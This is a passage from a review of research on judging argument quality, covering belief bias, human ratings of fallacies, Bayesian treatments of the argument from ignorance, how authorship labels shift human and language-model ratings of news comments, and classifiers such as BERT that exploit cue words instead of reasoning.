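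The evidence for belief bias remains strong. In *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, Robison and Unsworth (2016) found that 157 participants were slower and less accurate when validity and believability conflicted.

It is less clear whether the bias is irrational. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise, and in the cigarette example the false premise is that no addictive things are cheap. That argument is unsound by the everyday standard, which requires acceptable premises. A student who rejects it has broken the instructions but has not necessarily judged badly. Evans himself later criticised the method, writing with colleagues in *Uncertain deduction* (2015) that asking people to assume the premises and answer yes or no is a poor match for real-world reasoning. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues, in *What remains of "belief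 bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, go further and question the contrast between logic and belief, which they consider unnecessary in theories that treat reasoning as probabilistic.

Despite these criticisms, builders of contrast sets should include sound and unsound arguments for both welcome and unwelcome conclusions, and report the results separately.

### Reasonable and unreasonable moves in a discussion

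Syllogisms are very different from everyday argument. *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness* (van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels, 2009) reports more than a decade of tests of how people without training judge fallacies in conversation. The tests were based on pragma-dialectics, a theory that treats argument as a discussion meant to settle a disagreement on its merits, and a fallacy as a move that breaks a rule of such a discussion. For example, threatening an opponent breaks the rule that everyone may state or question a view, and telling a doubter to disprove your claim breaks the rule that you must defend what you say.

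Their first experiment covered personal attacks. Ninety-two Dutch secondary school students, mostly aged 16 or 17, who had never had lessons in argumentation, read 48 short dialogues. In each, one speaker gave an opinion with a reason and the other replied. The students rated the reply from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). In one dialogue, the first speaker praises the way a Ford drives and the second replies that the first knows nothing about cars. In a sound counterpart, someone who wants to borrow a car claims to be a great driver, and the owner replies that the borrower has damaged it twice. Both replies are personal, but the damage is relevant to whether the borrower drives well.

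The researchers gave the dialogues the same structure, used similar phrases in the sound and fallacious replies, and avoided controversial topics. The sound and fallacious dialogues still had different subjects, so they are matched sets rather than strict contrast pairs.

Later experiments used the same scale for other fallacies. These are some of the average ratings:

| Fallacy | Fallacious version | Sound counterpart |
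|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | 1.86 | 5.41 |
| Shifting the burden of proof | 2.37 | 4.51 |
| Argument from ignorance | 2.56 | 5.56 |
| Appeal to popularity | 2.77 | 5.88 |
| Direct personal attack | 2.91 | 5.29 |
| False analogy | 3.14 | 4.74 |
| Slippery slope | 3.31 | 5.31 |
| Appeal to pity | 3.86 | 5.06 |
| Attack on the opponent's motives | 3.89 | 5.29 |
| Appeal to consequences ("logical" variant) | 3.92 | 4.39 |
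| Accusation of hypocrisy (tu quoque) | 4.45 | 5.29 |

All 24 types of fallacious move in the book's summary had lower average ratings than their sound counterparts, and 23 averaged below 4, the middle of the scale.

The exception was tu quoque, or "you too", in which someone answers criticism by pointing out that the critic does the same thing. For example, someone advised to eat less chocolate might reply that the adviser's own belly is growing. Readers rated these replies at 4.92 in conversations at home but 3.66 in scientific discussions. They may have felt that people who give advice at home should follow it themselves, but that one scientist's bad statistics don't excuse another's.

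Readers also had trouble with the "logical" appeal to consequences, which rejects a factual claim because its truth would be unwelcome. Its sound counterpart is reductio ad absurdum, which refutes a claim by showing that it leads to something absurd. The ratings of the two versions did not differ reliably, partly because readers gave the sound one a middling 4.39. A small gap between ratings can therefore mean that readers undervalue good reasoning or that they overlook bad reasoning.

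Many of these fallacies are also rude, so readers might have been marking down only the bad manners. The researchers tested this by placing the personal attacks in conversations at home, which they described as informal, and in political and scientific discussions, which they described as formal. If readers were judging manners, they should have been most lenient at home and equally strict in the two formal settings. But they rated the attacks 4.09 at home, 3.94 in politics and 3.22 in science. These ratings fit a concern with argument better than a concern with politeness, although politeness could still have affected some comparisons.

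The argument from ignorance allows the closest comparison of sound and fallacious reasoning. In the fallacious dialogues, a doubter who has not been convinced of a claim concludes that the opposite must be true. One character, for example, decides that a dog is not ill because the other could not show that it was. In the most similar sound dialogues, the doubter concludes only that it is fair to remain in doubt. The fallacious dialogues had an average rating of 2.56, and the sound ones 5.01. When 51 students explained their ratings of two of the fallacious dialogues, about half of the 102 explanations clearly identified the mistake. For many other fallacies, students struggled to say what was wrong even when they gave a low rating.

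Readers in England, Germany, Spain and Indonesia ranked the personal attacks in the same order, rating direct attacks as less reasonable than tu quoque. Real letters to Dutch newspapers gave a similar result. One group of 50 college students gave abusive letters an average rating of 3.26, letters attacking someone's motives 4.41, and reasonable letters 5.28. A second group could not reliably tell tu quoque letters (4.77) from reasonable ones (5.10).

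Suitable letters were hard to find because most that accused someone of hypocrisy or hidden motives were also abusive. The researchers dropped one tu quoque letter after a trial in which readers objected mainly to its comparison of local Christians to "mini Bin Ladens". Abusive letters are realistic, but readers could rate them low for reasons other than the fallacy.

Belief bias reappeared when the researchers introduced controversial topics. Readers who agreed with an opinion rated attacks on it as less reasonable, whether or not the attacks were fallacious.

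These ratings also measure reasonableness in discussion, which is only partly a matter of soundness. A threat, for example, breaks the rules of discussion without offering any premises. Readers separated reasonable from fallacious versions somewhat less sharply when the fault lay in the type of argument, as with false analogies and slippery slopes. For these faults, the difference between the two versions explained an average of 26% of the variation in ratings, compared with 35% for moves that silence an opponent and 41% for moves that dodge the burden of proof. Van Eemeren and colleagues consider the differences among these three percentages small.

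### The same form with more or less evidence

Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that arguments from ignorance can be strong, and that the textbook examples are weak because of their content. A common textbook example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. "This drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" also relies on a lack of evidence, yet doctors use arguments like it.

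Their account uses Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence. If a "clean" study is one that finds no side effects, the rule says:

> P(safe | clean) = P(clean | safe) × P(safe) / [P(clean | safe) × P(safe) + P(clean | toxic) × P(toxic)]

Suppose a drug is as likely to be toxic as safe before anyone tests it. Suppose also that a small study detects a toxic drug 30% of the time and raises a false alarm about a safe one 5% of the time. A clean result then has a probability of 0.95 if the drug is safe and 0.70 if it is toxic. One clean study raises the probability of safety to 0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.5), or about 58%. More or better studies change the answer:

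| Evidence | Probability that the drug is safe |
|---|---|
| No studies | 50% |
| One clean study that detects 30% of toxic drugs | 58% |
| Ten such studies, all clean and independent | 95% |
| One clean study that detects 90% of toxic drugs | 90% |
| Fifty clean studies that detect only 5% of toxic drugs | 50% |

The fifty studies in the last row are worthless because they give an alarm equally often for toxic and safe drugs. The ghost argument has a similar problem. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) attributes its weakness to our poor ability to detect ghosts and to most of us already thinking ghosts improbable. Starting beliefs matter for drugs too. Someone who is at first 10% confident that the drug is safe should be 13% confident after one of the small clean studies and about 70% confident after ten.

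The same calculation explains why positive evidence often seems stronger. If the small study had found a side effect, the probability of toxicity would have risen 36 points, from 50% to 86%, whereas a clean result raises the probability of safety by only eight points.

In their 2004 experiment, Oaksford and Hahn found that people were more convinced by arguments that cited 50 studies than by arguments that cited one. A larger number is easy to notice, so Hahn and colleagues next varied the reliability of the source instead. They asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to rate how convinced a character in a dialogue should be, from 0 to 10. Arguments with more reliable sources averaged 5.58, and those with less reliable sources averaged 3.21. Positive arguments scored only 0.26 points higher than negative ones, and a stronger initial belief raised ratings by 0.15. All three differences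 were in the predicted direction, but this is a weaker test than checking whether ratings change by as much as Bayes' rule requires. Each participant also saw every version of every topic, which made it easier to guess what the researchers were varying.

A second experiment avoided that problem by showing each of 72 students only one version of each topic. It tested arguments with the structure of the ghost example, in which a lack of evidence against something supports its existence. Such an argument can work if the records are complete. For example, the fact that a colleague hasn't said he will miss the staff picnic is strong evidence that he will come if everyone has replied to the invitation, but weak evidence if nobody has. Students gave an average rating of 6.16 to the inference that a book was on the library shelf because the catalogue did not list it as absent. They gave 4.0 to the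 inference that it was absent because the catalogue did not list it as present.

Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extended the account to circular arguments and slippery slopes and ran experiments on all three types. They propose that the traditional fallacies are forms of argument whose strength depends on their content. Anyone who labels a text fallacious because of its form alone will therefore mislabel some good arguments. An invented pair makes the problem plain:

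> Fifty studies tested patients' livers and none reported liver damage, so the drug is probably safe for the liver.

> Fifty studies tested patients' hearing and none reported liver damage, so the drug is probably safe for the liver.

Both are arguments from ignorance, with the same number of studies and the same conclusion. The first is reasonably strong, but the second is hopeless because a hearing test would not reveal liver damage. A scorer that recognises only the form will score them alike.

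### Broken rules or weak evidence

Hahn and colleagues object that discussion rules cannot explain why one argument from ignorance is stronger than another in the same kind of discussion. Some philosophers say that the ghost argument is fallacious because it shifts the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues reply that negative evidence is sometimes a good reason, and a person who offers a good reason has met the burden of proof. In their view, saying that the ghost argument shifts the burden of proof assumes that its evidence is weak without explaining why.

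Supporters of the rules have good replies. A threat can be wrong even if the person making it is right about the facts, so calculating the probability of their claim doesn't show what is wrong with the threat. The rules also cover the arguments themselves as well as conduct. One requires people to use an appropriate type of argument and apply it correctly, so arguments of the same form can be good or bad. Pragma-dialectics also considers context, not just form, when identifying fallacies. Van Eemeren and colleagues say that a personal attack is fallacious only when it breaks a rule at that stage of the discussion, and that questioning an expert's reliability can be entirely proper.

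The two sides are also partly discussing different arguments. In the Dutch dialogues, the doubter's only evidence is that the other person has not been convincing. In the drug example, researchers have looked for side effects and found none. A Bayesian can agree that the doubter's evidence is usually poor, and the Dutch ratings do not show that readers would reject the argument about the drug.

Readers' ratings cannot establish which theory is the right standard. De Angelis, in *The Conventional Validity of Pragma-Dialectical Theory*, points out that pragma-dialectics prescribes how people ought to argue, so evidence about ordinary readers can test only whether they share its norms. The same applies to Bayes' rule. If people ignored the number of studies, that would not justify ignoring it.

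The Bayesian account has an advantage for judging whether premises support a conclusion, because it explains what would make the support stronger or weaker. Its main difficulty is that people start with different beliefs, so the same argument can convince one reader and leave another doubtful. A paired test largely avoids this because readers only have to rank the two arguments. Whatever readers believed at first, unless they were already certain, ten clean studies should raise their belief in the drug's safety more than one study would.

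*Belief bias and representation in assessing the Bayesian rationality of others* describes experiments in which participants judged whether another person's decision was reasonable in a task built on Bayes' rule. Participants knew whether the decision was factually correct, which the other person did not, and this knowledge biased their ratings. The ratings followed the evidence more closely when icons displayed the frequencies than when participants saw only numbers. People who check the labels in a contrast set could be biased in the same way, so it helps to choose conclusions whose truth they don't already know.

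## People and language models rating the same news comments

Knowing who wrote an argument can bias a reader, much as knowing whether its conclusion is true can. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking 505 people and three language models to rate the reasoning in the same short comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, and the study varied what the raters were told about the author. People with no information about the author gave the fallacious comments much lower scores than the sound ones. Most of that difference disappeared when they believed that a person had written the comments. The models' ratings hardly changed.

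### Where the comments came from

The comments come from CoCoLoFa, a collection of 7,706 comments on 648 news articles that Yeh, Wan and Huang built for *COCOLOFA* (2024). They paid 143 crowd workers to read news articles and comment on them. Most of the time they asked for a particular fallacy and gave a short definition of it, and otherwise they asked for a comment without a fallacy. After writing a first draft, workers asked GPT-4 for suggestions. GPT-4 had hidden instructions to make its use of the fallacy "as subtle as possible". Workers had to type their comments themselves, and they followed the suggestion completely in only 3% of cases.

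The collection covers eight fallacies. To check the labels, Yeh and colleagues had two experts with doctorates in linguistics read 237 comments and mark the fallacies. The last column of this table gives the experts' agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

| Fallacy | What the writer does | Expert agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | Treats an expert's word as enough proof | 0.46 |
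| Appeal to majority | Treats a belief as true because many people hold it | 0.63 |
| Appeal to nature | Treats something as good because it is natural | 0.43 |
| Appeal to tradition | Treats something as right because people have long done it | 0.56 |
| Appeal to worse problems | Dismisses a complaint because bigger problems exist | 0.74 |
| False dilemma | Offers two options when there are more | 0.27 |
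| Hasty generalisation | Draws a broad conclusion from a small or unusual sample | 0.21 |
| Slippery slope | Predicts, without good reason, that a small step will end in disaster | 0.68 |

The two experts usually agreed on the type of fallacy when they both saw one, but they often disagreed about whether there was one. Their agreement on whether a comment had no fallacy was only 0.28. For example, one comment on abortion law argued that the majority's voice should guide lawmakers because that is what democracy means. One expert called this a fallacy, and the other thought it was a legitimate point about democracy.

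One of Nahar and colleagues' examples is open to the same doubt. In a comment labelled as an appeal to tradition, the writer argues that fear of snakes has long saved lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. A charitable reader could reply that saving lives is a good reason to keep a tradition.

### One comment per article

Nahar and colleagues chose 48 articles on fairly neutral subjects, such as digital rights, the environment and culture, to keep political opinions out of the ratings. Each article came with one fallacious comment and one that was sound, or at least had no labelled fallacy. They divided the articles into three groups of 16 and combined each pair of groups to make three sets of 32. They made two versions of each set, and each article appeared with its fallacious comment in one version and its sound comment in the other.

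Each participant saw one version, which contained 16 fallacious comments (two of each type) and 16 sound ones, but never both comments on the same article. If a headline makes any comment look sensible, this counterbalancing keeps it from favoring either the sound or the fallacious comments.

The two comments on an article share a headline but not their wording, so they are not contrast pairs in the strict sense. Different workers wrote them, and the comments could differ in their conclusions, their length and how skillfully they argued. This is a much looser contrast than changing "picked at random" to "chosen for their fitness", and some of the score gap may come from these other differences.

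The comparison between labels is much better controlled because the same comments appeared under every label. If the score gap changes with the label, the wording of the comments cannot explain the change.

The participants were adults in the United States, recruited through the survey site Prolific in January 2026. Each belonged to one of five groups of about 100. One group received no information about who wrote the comments. The researchers told the other four groups, respectively, that all the comments came from a human, from AI, from a human with AI assistance, and from AI with human assistance. In fact every comment came from a human with AI assistance, as the researchers explained afterwards.

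After a brief introduction to fallacies, participants rated how logically accurate each comment's reasoning was, from 1 ("not at all") through 3 ("somewhat") to 5 ("completely"). They also rated their confidence in that judgment from 1 to 5. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the same statements about the author and used the same scales. Each model rated each comment separately, three times.

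### How the label changed the score gap

Each cell below gives the score gap, sound minus fallacious.

| Stated author | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 3.87 − 2.40 = 1.47 | 3.52 − 2.72 = 0.80 | 3.67 − 2.33 = 1.34 | 2.94 − 2.20 = 0.74 |
| Human | 3.77 − 3.35 = 0.42 | 3.50 − 2.83 = 0.67 | 3.67 − 2.41 = 1.26 | 3.00 − 2.22 = 0.78 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 − 3.37 = 0.49 | 3.38 − 2.66 = 0.72 | 3.65 − 2.43 = 1.22 | 2.88 − 2.20 = 0.68 |
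| AI with human assistance | 3.88 − 2.59 = 1.29 | 3.27 − 2.62 = 0.65 | 3.52 − 2.29 = 1.23 | 2.75 − 2.16 = 0.59 |
| AI | 3.81 − 2.53 = 1.28 | 3.23 − 2.58 = 0.65 | 3.46 − 2.29 = 1.17 | 2.67 − 2.18 = 0.49 |

The gap between people's average scores for sound and fallacious comments fell from 1.47 with no label to 0.42 when the comments were labeled as human-written, a drop of about 70%. Nearly all of the drop came from higher scores for the fallacious comments, whose average rose from 2.40 to 3.35. The sound comments averaged between 3.77 and 3.88 under every label. The AI label made little difference compared with no label, so people were mainly being lenient toward human authors rather than penalizing AI.

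One explanation is that readers give a comment nearly 4 by default and lower the rating only if they notice a flaw. Readers who trust the author would look less closely and miss more flaws, but their ratings of sound comments would stay the same. Consistent with this, participants in the two lenient groups spent about 25 minutes on the comments, compared with 28 in the other groups. They may instead have read just as closely but supplied missing premises for a human author that they would not supply for a machine.

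Neither account explains why people who saw no label were so strict, since they could reasonably have assumed that people write news comments. At the end, the researchers asked all 505 participants which sources they preferred, and 461 ranked undisclosed authorship last, even though the group that saw no label had been best at telling sound comments from fallacious ones.

About 82% of participants named the label correctly at the end, and the results were almost the same when the researchers analysed only those people.

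Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker effect in a smaller experiment, reported in *Label Effects*. They asked 40 people how much they trusted answers to health questions, and a human label raised the average from 3.67 to 3.80 on a 5-point scale. But those answers had no planted errors, and people in the news study also rated sound comments about the same under every label, so the label may matter most when there is a flaw that readers could overlook.

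The models' score gaps varied much less with the label than people's did. Claude's gap changed the most, from 0.78 with the human label to 0.49 with the AI label, but the change was not statistically significant. The label also had little effect on two smaller models with downloadable weights.

Sun and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about models. All eight models they tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave identical health answers higher trust ratings under a human label. Nahar and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the task, but their own averages lean in the same direction. All three of their models rated both kinds of comment slightly lower under the AI label than under the human one, by 0.21 to 0.33 points for sound comments and 0.04 to 0.25 for fallacious ones. The label had a small but significant effect overall, although no single difference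 was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

A label can therefore shift a model's scores without much affecting how well the model separates good reasoning from bad. The shift matters little when comparing two arguments with the same label, but it could matter when comparing a human-labelled argument with an AI-labelled one, or when an argument has to reach a fixed score to pass.

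The averages in the table are adjusted figures from a statistical model. Nahar and colleagues also report plain averages for the language models, with score gaps about 0.55 points larger than those in the table. With no label, the plain gaps are 1.35 for GPT-5.2, 1.90 for Gemini and 1.29 for Claude. The difference probably comes from the adjustment. It is nearly the same for every label, so it does not affect the finding that the models' gaps are stable.

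On the adjusted figures, people with no label have a larger gap (1.47) than any of the models. If that figure stands, Gemini has a larger gap than they do on the plain averages, and the other two models come close. These results can't settle whether people or models are better at telling the comments apart.

### Strict or discerning

Claude gave the fallacious comments the lowest scores of any rater, but it also gave the sound comments only 2.94 with no label, when people gave them 3.87. Low scores for fallacies don't show that a scorer can recognize them, because it could get the same scores by taking a point off everything. Taking a point off everything wouldn't change the gap between the average scores for sound and fallacious comments. By that measure, Gemini was the best of the three models at telling the two apart, and Claude was no better than GPT-5.2, which gave higher scores.

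Nahar and colleagues also tried two other prompts, and the results show that strictness and discernment can move in opposite directions. One prompt told the model to identify the main claim and look for flaws before giving a rating. The other told it that it was an expert in logical reasoning. These are the plain averages with no label:

| Prompt | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
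|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.79 − 2.44 = 1.35 | 3.94 − 2.04 = 1.90 | 3.21 − 1.92 = 1.29 |
| Step by step | 3.54 − 2.29 = 1.25 | 3.29 − 1.65 = 1.64 | 2.92 − 1.81 = 1.11 |
| Expert | 3.31 − 2.17 = 1.14 | 3.96 − 2.06 = 1.90 | 2.71 − 1.83 = 0.88 |

Asking for step-by-step analysis lowered every average and narrowed every gap between sound and fallacious comments. The expert prompt had the same effect on GPT-5.2 and Claude but left Gemini's scores almost unchanged. With that prompt, Claude rated the sound comments half a point lower and the fallacious ones less than a tenth of a point lower. This difference may be partly because the scale stops at 1, so scores already below 2 have little room to fall.

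The score gap can mislead too, because it ignores how much the scores vary. Suppose one scorer gives every sound comment 3 and every fallacious comment 2. Its gap is only 1 point, but it ranks every pair correctly. Another gives half the sound comments 5 and the rest 3, and half the fallacious comments 4 and the rest 1. Its gap is larger, at 1.5 points, but if the comments are paired at random, a quarter of the pairs will match a sound comment scored 3 with a fallacious one scored 4, and the scorer will rank those pairs wrongly. A model that uses only the middle of the scale might therefore separate sound comments from fallacious ones better than its gap suggests.

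Pair accuracy would help answer this for the models, since each model rated both comments on every article. The averages alone do not show it. For people, measuring pair accuracy would require a different design, in which the same person rates both comments.

Claude may also not have been wrong to score the sound comments low. "No fallacy" in CoCoLoFa mainly means that the worker was asked to write a comment without one. Such a comment can still be an opinion with little evidence, and a rating of 3, "somewhat logically accurate", might be fair. If sound arguments that use the same schemes as the fallacies are as rare in CoCoLoFa as in the texts that Singh and colleagues checked, a rater could also get a large score gap by marking down any comment that appeals to tradition or to an expert, without judging whether the appeal is reasonable.

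### Fallacy types and confidence

People and models rated different fallacies as convincing. People rated hasty generalisations and false dilemmas higher than several other types, and rated slippery slopes and appeals to the majority lower. The models gave their highest ratings to appeals to nature and tradition, and lower ratings to false dilemmas, slippery slopes and appeals to worse problems. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people and models could therefore compensate for each other's weaknesses.

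The two fallacy types that people rated most generously are also the two on which the CoCoLoFa experts agreed least. Some of those comments may not be clearly fallacious, and if so, rating them highly is not a mistake. This explains the false dilemma ratings less well, because the models did mark those comments down. The experiment had only about six comments of each type, so one or two unusual ones could also change how the types rank.

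Confidence hardly depended on whether a comment was fallacious. People's confidence averaged 3.86 for fallacious comments and 3.90 for sound ones. The models averaged higher, between about 4.0 and 4.7. Claude was slightly more confident about the fallacious comments than the sound ones (with no label, 4.27 against 4.04).

Raters were asked how sure they were of their own rating, so high confidence about a fallacious comment can be reasonable. A reader who gives a bad argument 1 out of 5 should be confident, and a clear flaw may make the decision easier. It is more worrying that people's confidence did not fall when their ratings got worse. With the human label, their confidence averaged 3.79 for fallacious comments and 3.78 for sound ones, close to the levels in the other groups, so someone collecting these ratings could not have used confidence to find the group that missed the most flaws.

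Confidence was slightly more informative about fallacy types. People were less sure of their ratings of hasty generalisations, which, if the labels are right, they tended to rate too high. The models were most confident about appeals to nature and tradition, the types they rated most generously.

### The same fallacy in emotional language

Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, kept the fallacy in each argument and changed the emotional tone. They took 200 short fallacious arguments from educational websites and had four language models write 800 emotional versions. The models added a vivid image or a personal story, or swapped in loaded words. For example, one model took the argument that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them, and added a sentence about the joy of watching them dart around the room.

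These control edits change unsound arguments, so a reader who judges only soundness should judge the original and edited versions the same. Three readers labelled each argument with one of five fallacies or "none", and rated how convincing it was from 1 to 5.

The emotional versions made the fallacies harder to identify. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which combines how many examples of each fallacy readers found with how often they were right when they named it. The score fell from 0.563 for the originals to an average of about 0.48 for the emotional versions, a relative drop of 14.5%. The share of arguments that readers called fallacious at all fell less, from about 91% to 86%.

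Perceived convincingness rose by only 0.04 standard deviations. Readers found most of the arguments weak in every version, with an average rating of 1.67 out of 5, so emotional language did not make them convincing. A scorer trained on these ratings would learn little about the readers' growing trouble naming the fallacy.

Extra length is probably not the main cause, because loaded words add the least text but lowered the F1 score about as much (to 0.473) as added stories did (to 0.468). The loaded words may have changed the meaning of some comments as well as the tone. One edit replaced "don't like" with "hate" in the claim that people who don't like K-pop are racist, which alters whom the claim is about. In an earlier check of a sample of edits, annotators judged that 89% preserved the original reasoning, and the researchers then dropped the kind of edit that damaged it most often.

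The experiment also included no sound arguments, so the fall from 91% to 86% could mean that readers became worse at telling fallacies from sound arguments, or just more reluctant to call anything a fallacy. Distinguishing the two would require sound arguments in the same emotional language.

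## Trained classifiers that read cue words instead of reasoning

A classifier learns whatever separates the labels in its training examples. If the right answers contain the word "not" more often than the wrong ones, it can learn to look for that word instead of following the reasoning. The best-known case is the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, on which BERT, a 2018 model, came within three points of untrained people. "Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments" (2019) added a mirror image of every item, with the claim negated and the right and wrong answers swapped, and BERT then did no better than chance.

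### Choosing the missing premise

Most everyday arguments leave out a premise. "It is raining, so take an umbrella" assumes that getting wet is bad. Argumentation researchers call this unstated link a warrant, and *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) tests whether a system can pick the right one. Each item gives a claim, a reason, a short description of the debate and two candidate warrants. The reason supports the claim if combined with the right warrant, and the opposite claim if combined with the wrong one. The two completed arguments are close to a contrast pair because they differ in a single premise, often by only a word or two.

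The arguments came from readers' comments on New York Times debates. Crowd workers first wrote the wrong warrant by explaining how a commenter's reason could support the opposite claim. Workers then changed that sentence as little as possible to make it support the original claim. One commenter wanted to ban the declawing of cats because cats need their claws for defence. The wrong warrant was that most house cats don't face enemies, and the right one was that they do. The collection has 1,970 items, and the 444 from debates in 2017 form the test set.

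In a survey, 173 people averaged 79.8% on a sample of the test items, and those with extensive training in reasoning averaged 90.9%. Familiarity with the topic made almost no difference. The best neural network in the paper scored 56%, where guessing gives 50%.

Workers wrote each right warrant by editing a wrong one, so any editing habit, such as adding or removing a negation, affected only the right warrants and could give the answer away. Habernal and colleagues used one such trace as a baseline. They had a simple language model choose the less natural-sounding warrant, reasoning that a rewritten sentence may be slightly less coherent. This rule ignores the claim and the reason, yet it was right on 61.7% of the development items (a separate set for tuning models), but only 50% of the test items.

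### The word "not" and the mirrored items

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) trained it further on the warrant task 20 times. The best run scored 77.0% and the median run 71.2%. Niven and Kao doubted that BERT had the background knowledge to score that high, so they looked for words in the warrants that gave the answer away.

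The strongest cue word was "not". It appears in only one of the two warrants in 64% of the items, and that warrant is the right one in 61% of those items. A program that picks the warrant with "not" in those items and guesses on the rest would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%, overall.

The word "not" alone can't explain BERT's result. In the test set, the warrant with "not" is right only 52% of the time, so a program that picks that warrant would score about 52%. BERT must have combined many weaker cues. Niven and Kao list candidates including "is", "do", "are", "will not" and "cannot", and they found that BERT relied on "not" less than simpler models did.

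Niven and Kao got better evidence by removing the argument. Given only the two warrants, with no claim or reason, BERT still reached 71.2% in its best run. Reasoning can't explain that score, because which warrant is right depends on the claim. Adding the reason raised the best run to 75.0%, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73.2%. Niven and Kao add these gains of four and two points to the 71% to get 77%, and conclude that cues account for BERT's entire score. That sum is unreliable because it uses the best of many runs, and the median runs got worse when either part was added. Still, BERT clearly didn't need the argument to get most of its score.

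The mirrored items settle the matter more cleanly. For each item, Niven and Kao added a copy with the claim negated and the right answer switched. In this example, both versions give the reason that people can choose not to use Google:

| | Original item | Mirrored item |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to support | Google is not a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
| "Other search engines do not redirect to Google" | Right warrant | Wrong warrant |
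| "All other search engines redirect to Google" | Wrong warrant | Right warrant |

A rule that uses only the warrants must choose the same warrant in an original item and its mirror, so it is right once and wrong once. If "not" marks the right warrant in 61 of 100 original items, it marks the wrong one in 61 of their 100 mirrors, so choosing the warrant with "not" gives 61 + 39 = 100 correct answers out of 200. The same holds for length, fluency and every other property of the warrants, including cues that nobody has noticed.

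BERT's accuracy fell accordingly:

| What BERT received | Original test, median (best) | Mirrored test, median (best) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 71.2% (77.0%) | 50.5% (53.3%) |
| Warrants only | 67.5% (71.2%) | 50.1% (50.2%) |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4% (75.0%) | 50.0% (50.2%) |
| Claim and warrants | 50.3% (73.2%) | 50.0% (51.8%) |

Niven and Kao give no human score for the mirrored test, and people might find it harder than the original. A mirrored item works only if the "wrong" warrant connects the reason to the opposite claim, and Habernal and colleagues asked only that this connection be plausible. They discarded the least logical 30% or so, but some of the remaining mirrored items are probably weak arguments. Even so, this doesn't make BERT's original score better evidence of reasoning, since a model could score 71% using the warrants alone.

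Mirroring also leaves one kind of cue in place. In the Google example, the correct warrant contains "not" only when the claim does, so a program that matched negations would get both items right without using any facts about search engines. Niven and Kao report that BERT did beat chance when they included mirrored items in the training data, which they attribute to cues from combinations of words in the claim and the warrant. They say they trained on the original items for their main result so that such combinations would not carry over to the test, although one table caption contradicts this. Habernal and colleagues had earlier added opposite-claim twins to their training data, and their networks then did no better than chance.

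BERT is small and old by current standards, so its failure is weak evidence about newer models. Ajjour and colleagues gave the original warrant task to 11 more recent models, but without the mirrors, and they report only an average over five reasoning tasks. GPT-4.1 had the best average, an F1 score of 0.56. Trained classifiers still have the problem, though. *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (2025) tested models that detect arguments in text on datasets they had not been trained on, and concluded in its subtitle that they "learn datasets, not arguments".

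### Retraining a fallacy detector on 703 pairs

One remedy for a classifier that has learned the wrong cue is to train it on pairs in which the cue appears in both the sound and the unsound argument. *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Singh, 2026) tests this on a fallacy detector built on DeBERTa, a more recent relative of BERT, and trained on the CoCoLoFa news comments to label an argument valid or fallacious.

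The detector worked well on CoCoLoFa comments and badly elsewhere. For example, it flagged as fallacious an argument that several studies show exercise is good for the heart, and that the speaker should therefore go to the gym more often. Singh attributes the mistake to the words "studies" and "therefore", which the detector had apparently learned to associate with fallacies.

Singh had GPT-4 write 703 pairs, each with a valid argument and a fallacious one that were supposed to differ as little as possible. A manual check found 84% raw agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, which together imply chance agreement of about 50%. Roughly one judgment in six was disputed. That rate of disagreement is tolerable in training data but would be high for a test.

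One version of the detector was trained on CoCoLoFa alone, another on CoCoLoFa plus one copy of each pair, and the final version on CoCoLoFa plus three copies of each pair. Repeating examples, called oversampling, gives a small set more weight in training when it is combined with a larger one. It brought the added material to 2,109 pairs, or 4,218 arguments, more than half the size of the CoCoLoFa collection.

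The main test used 300 arguments from Reddit and other sources, half of them valid. Singh deliberately included many valid arguments that resemble fallacies, like the one about exercise.

| Training data | F1 on CoCoLoFa | Fallacies caught | Valid arguments flagged | Accuracy on the 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoLoFa only | 86.2 | 126 of 150 (84.0%) | 96 of 150 (64.0%) | 60.0% |
| With each pair once | – | 150 of 150 (100%) | 54 of 150 (36.0%) | 82.0% |
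| With each pair three times | 86.6 | 143 of 150 (95.3%) | 40 of 150 (26.7%) | 84.3% |

Before retraining, the detector flagged 84% of the fallacious arguments and 64% of the valid ones, so a flag was only weak evidence of a fallacy. After retraining, it caught more fallacies and raised fewer false alarms, so the improvement did not come simply from flagging fewer arguments. But the original and retrained detectors performed almost the same on the CoCoLoFa test set. A developer who relied on that test, as developers usually do, would not have known that the original was much worse on unfamiliar arguments.

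Adding the pairs mattered more than oversampling them. A single copy of the pairs removed 42 of the 56 false alarms that the final version avoided. Going from one copy to three removed the other 14 but missed seven more fallacies, for a net gain of seven correct answers out of 300. Singh trained each version once, and these networks vary from run to run, so the gain from oversampling could be chance. The overall drop in false alarms is too large for sampling error on 150 arguments to explain (the 95% interval around 26.7% runs from about 20% to 34%).

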